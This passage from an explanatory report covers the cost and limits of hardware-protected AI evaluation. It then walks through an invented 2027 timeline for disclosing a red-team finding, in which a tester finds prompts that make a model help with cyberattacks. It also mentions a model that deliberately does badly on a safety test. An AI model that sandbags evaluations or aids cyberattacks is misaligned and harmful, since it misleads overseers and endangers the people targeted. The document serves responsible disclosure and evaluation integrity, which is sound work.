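The protected test therefore cost about 48 times as much as a normal one on a graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it compares the two unprotected versions. A protected test of 200 questions with 1,000 tokens each would cost $11.60 instead of 24 cents and take about 30 hours instead of 17 minutes. A developer could easily afford to check a small model this way once.

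Scale is a bigger problem than cost. Leading models are far larger than the one in the study and need many graphics chips working together, which Schnabl and colleagues said the protected hardware couldn't yet support. They expect a version on suitable graphics chips to cost as little as five times the normal amount. Compressing the model to fit the hardware could also change the outcome of a safety test. If the threshold for concern had been 55%, the compressed copy would have been below it and the full model above it.

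Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. They could repeat the test on machines from several makers to make a false score harder to produce, but then a weakness in any one machine could leak the model or the questions.

Even with perfect hardware, an accurately reported score could come from a bad test or from a model that deliberately did badly. The method also suits fixed lists of questions much better than red-teaming, in which people read each answer before deciding what to try next. For red-team findings, testers still have to rely mainly on registration, commitments and witnesses.

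### One finding from discovery to publication

In this invented example, an outside tester examines a model that a developer runs on its own servers. They have agreed on a 90-day deadline, with publication 30 days after a fix if the developer fixes the problem sooner. The tester divides its report into the four parts described earlier.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What an auditor can verify |
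|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The tester registers a two-week red-team session and promises to log every successful attack | The plan existed before the test |
| 10 February | The tester finds prompts that make the model help with cyberattacks | Nothing yet |
| 11 February | The tester time-stamps and publishes the root hash, and gives a copy to a custodian | The report existed by this date, and the custodian confirms that it is readable |
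| 12 February | The developer receives the report and signs a receipt that quotes the hash | The developer knew by this date, so the deadline is 13 May |
| 15 February | A government institute tries the prompts | A second organisation says that they work |
| 22 March | The developer installs a fix, but the tester finds variants that still work | Nothing new, because the retest is private |
| 6 April | After a second repair, the tester finds no working variant and commits to a report on the retests | A retest report existed by this date |
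| 6 May | The tester publishes the retest report and three of the four original parts, but not the prompts | The published parts match the hashes, and one part is missing |
| 8 November | A reviewer decides whether to release the prompts | If released, they are the ones from February |

The public entry on 11 February should contain only a number, a hash and a date. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes posting a proposed fix for a web software library and seeing attempts to exploit the flaw within minutes. Madhavapeddy's AI agents could also find the flaw from only a rough description. An entry reading "cyberattack prompts, translated into a rare language" could help attackers in the same way.

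Some evaluators already routinely notify developers in private, as happens here on 12 February. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that provides for advance notice of serious flaws, including jailbreaks that work on almost any request, where this is likely to reduce harm. Transluce treats most other bad behaviour by models separately. The signed receipt is an extra precaution that prevents the developer from later claiming it heard about the problem in March.

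The prompts stay secret in May because similar ones still work on another company's model. The redaction log includes a general reason and the date of the November review, but not the other company's name. If the developer had ignored the report, the custodian would have published the same three parts on 13 May, and readers would have learned that the weakness was still not fixed.

A developer in a hurry might be most tempted to skip the government institute's test on 15 February. Once the developer has repaired the model, nobody can use the public version to confirm that the attack worked. The hash would still prove that the tester had described an attack in February, but without the institute's test or a preserved copy of the old model, outsiders would have to take the tester's word that it had succeeded.
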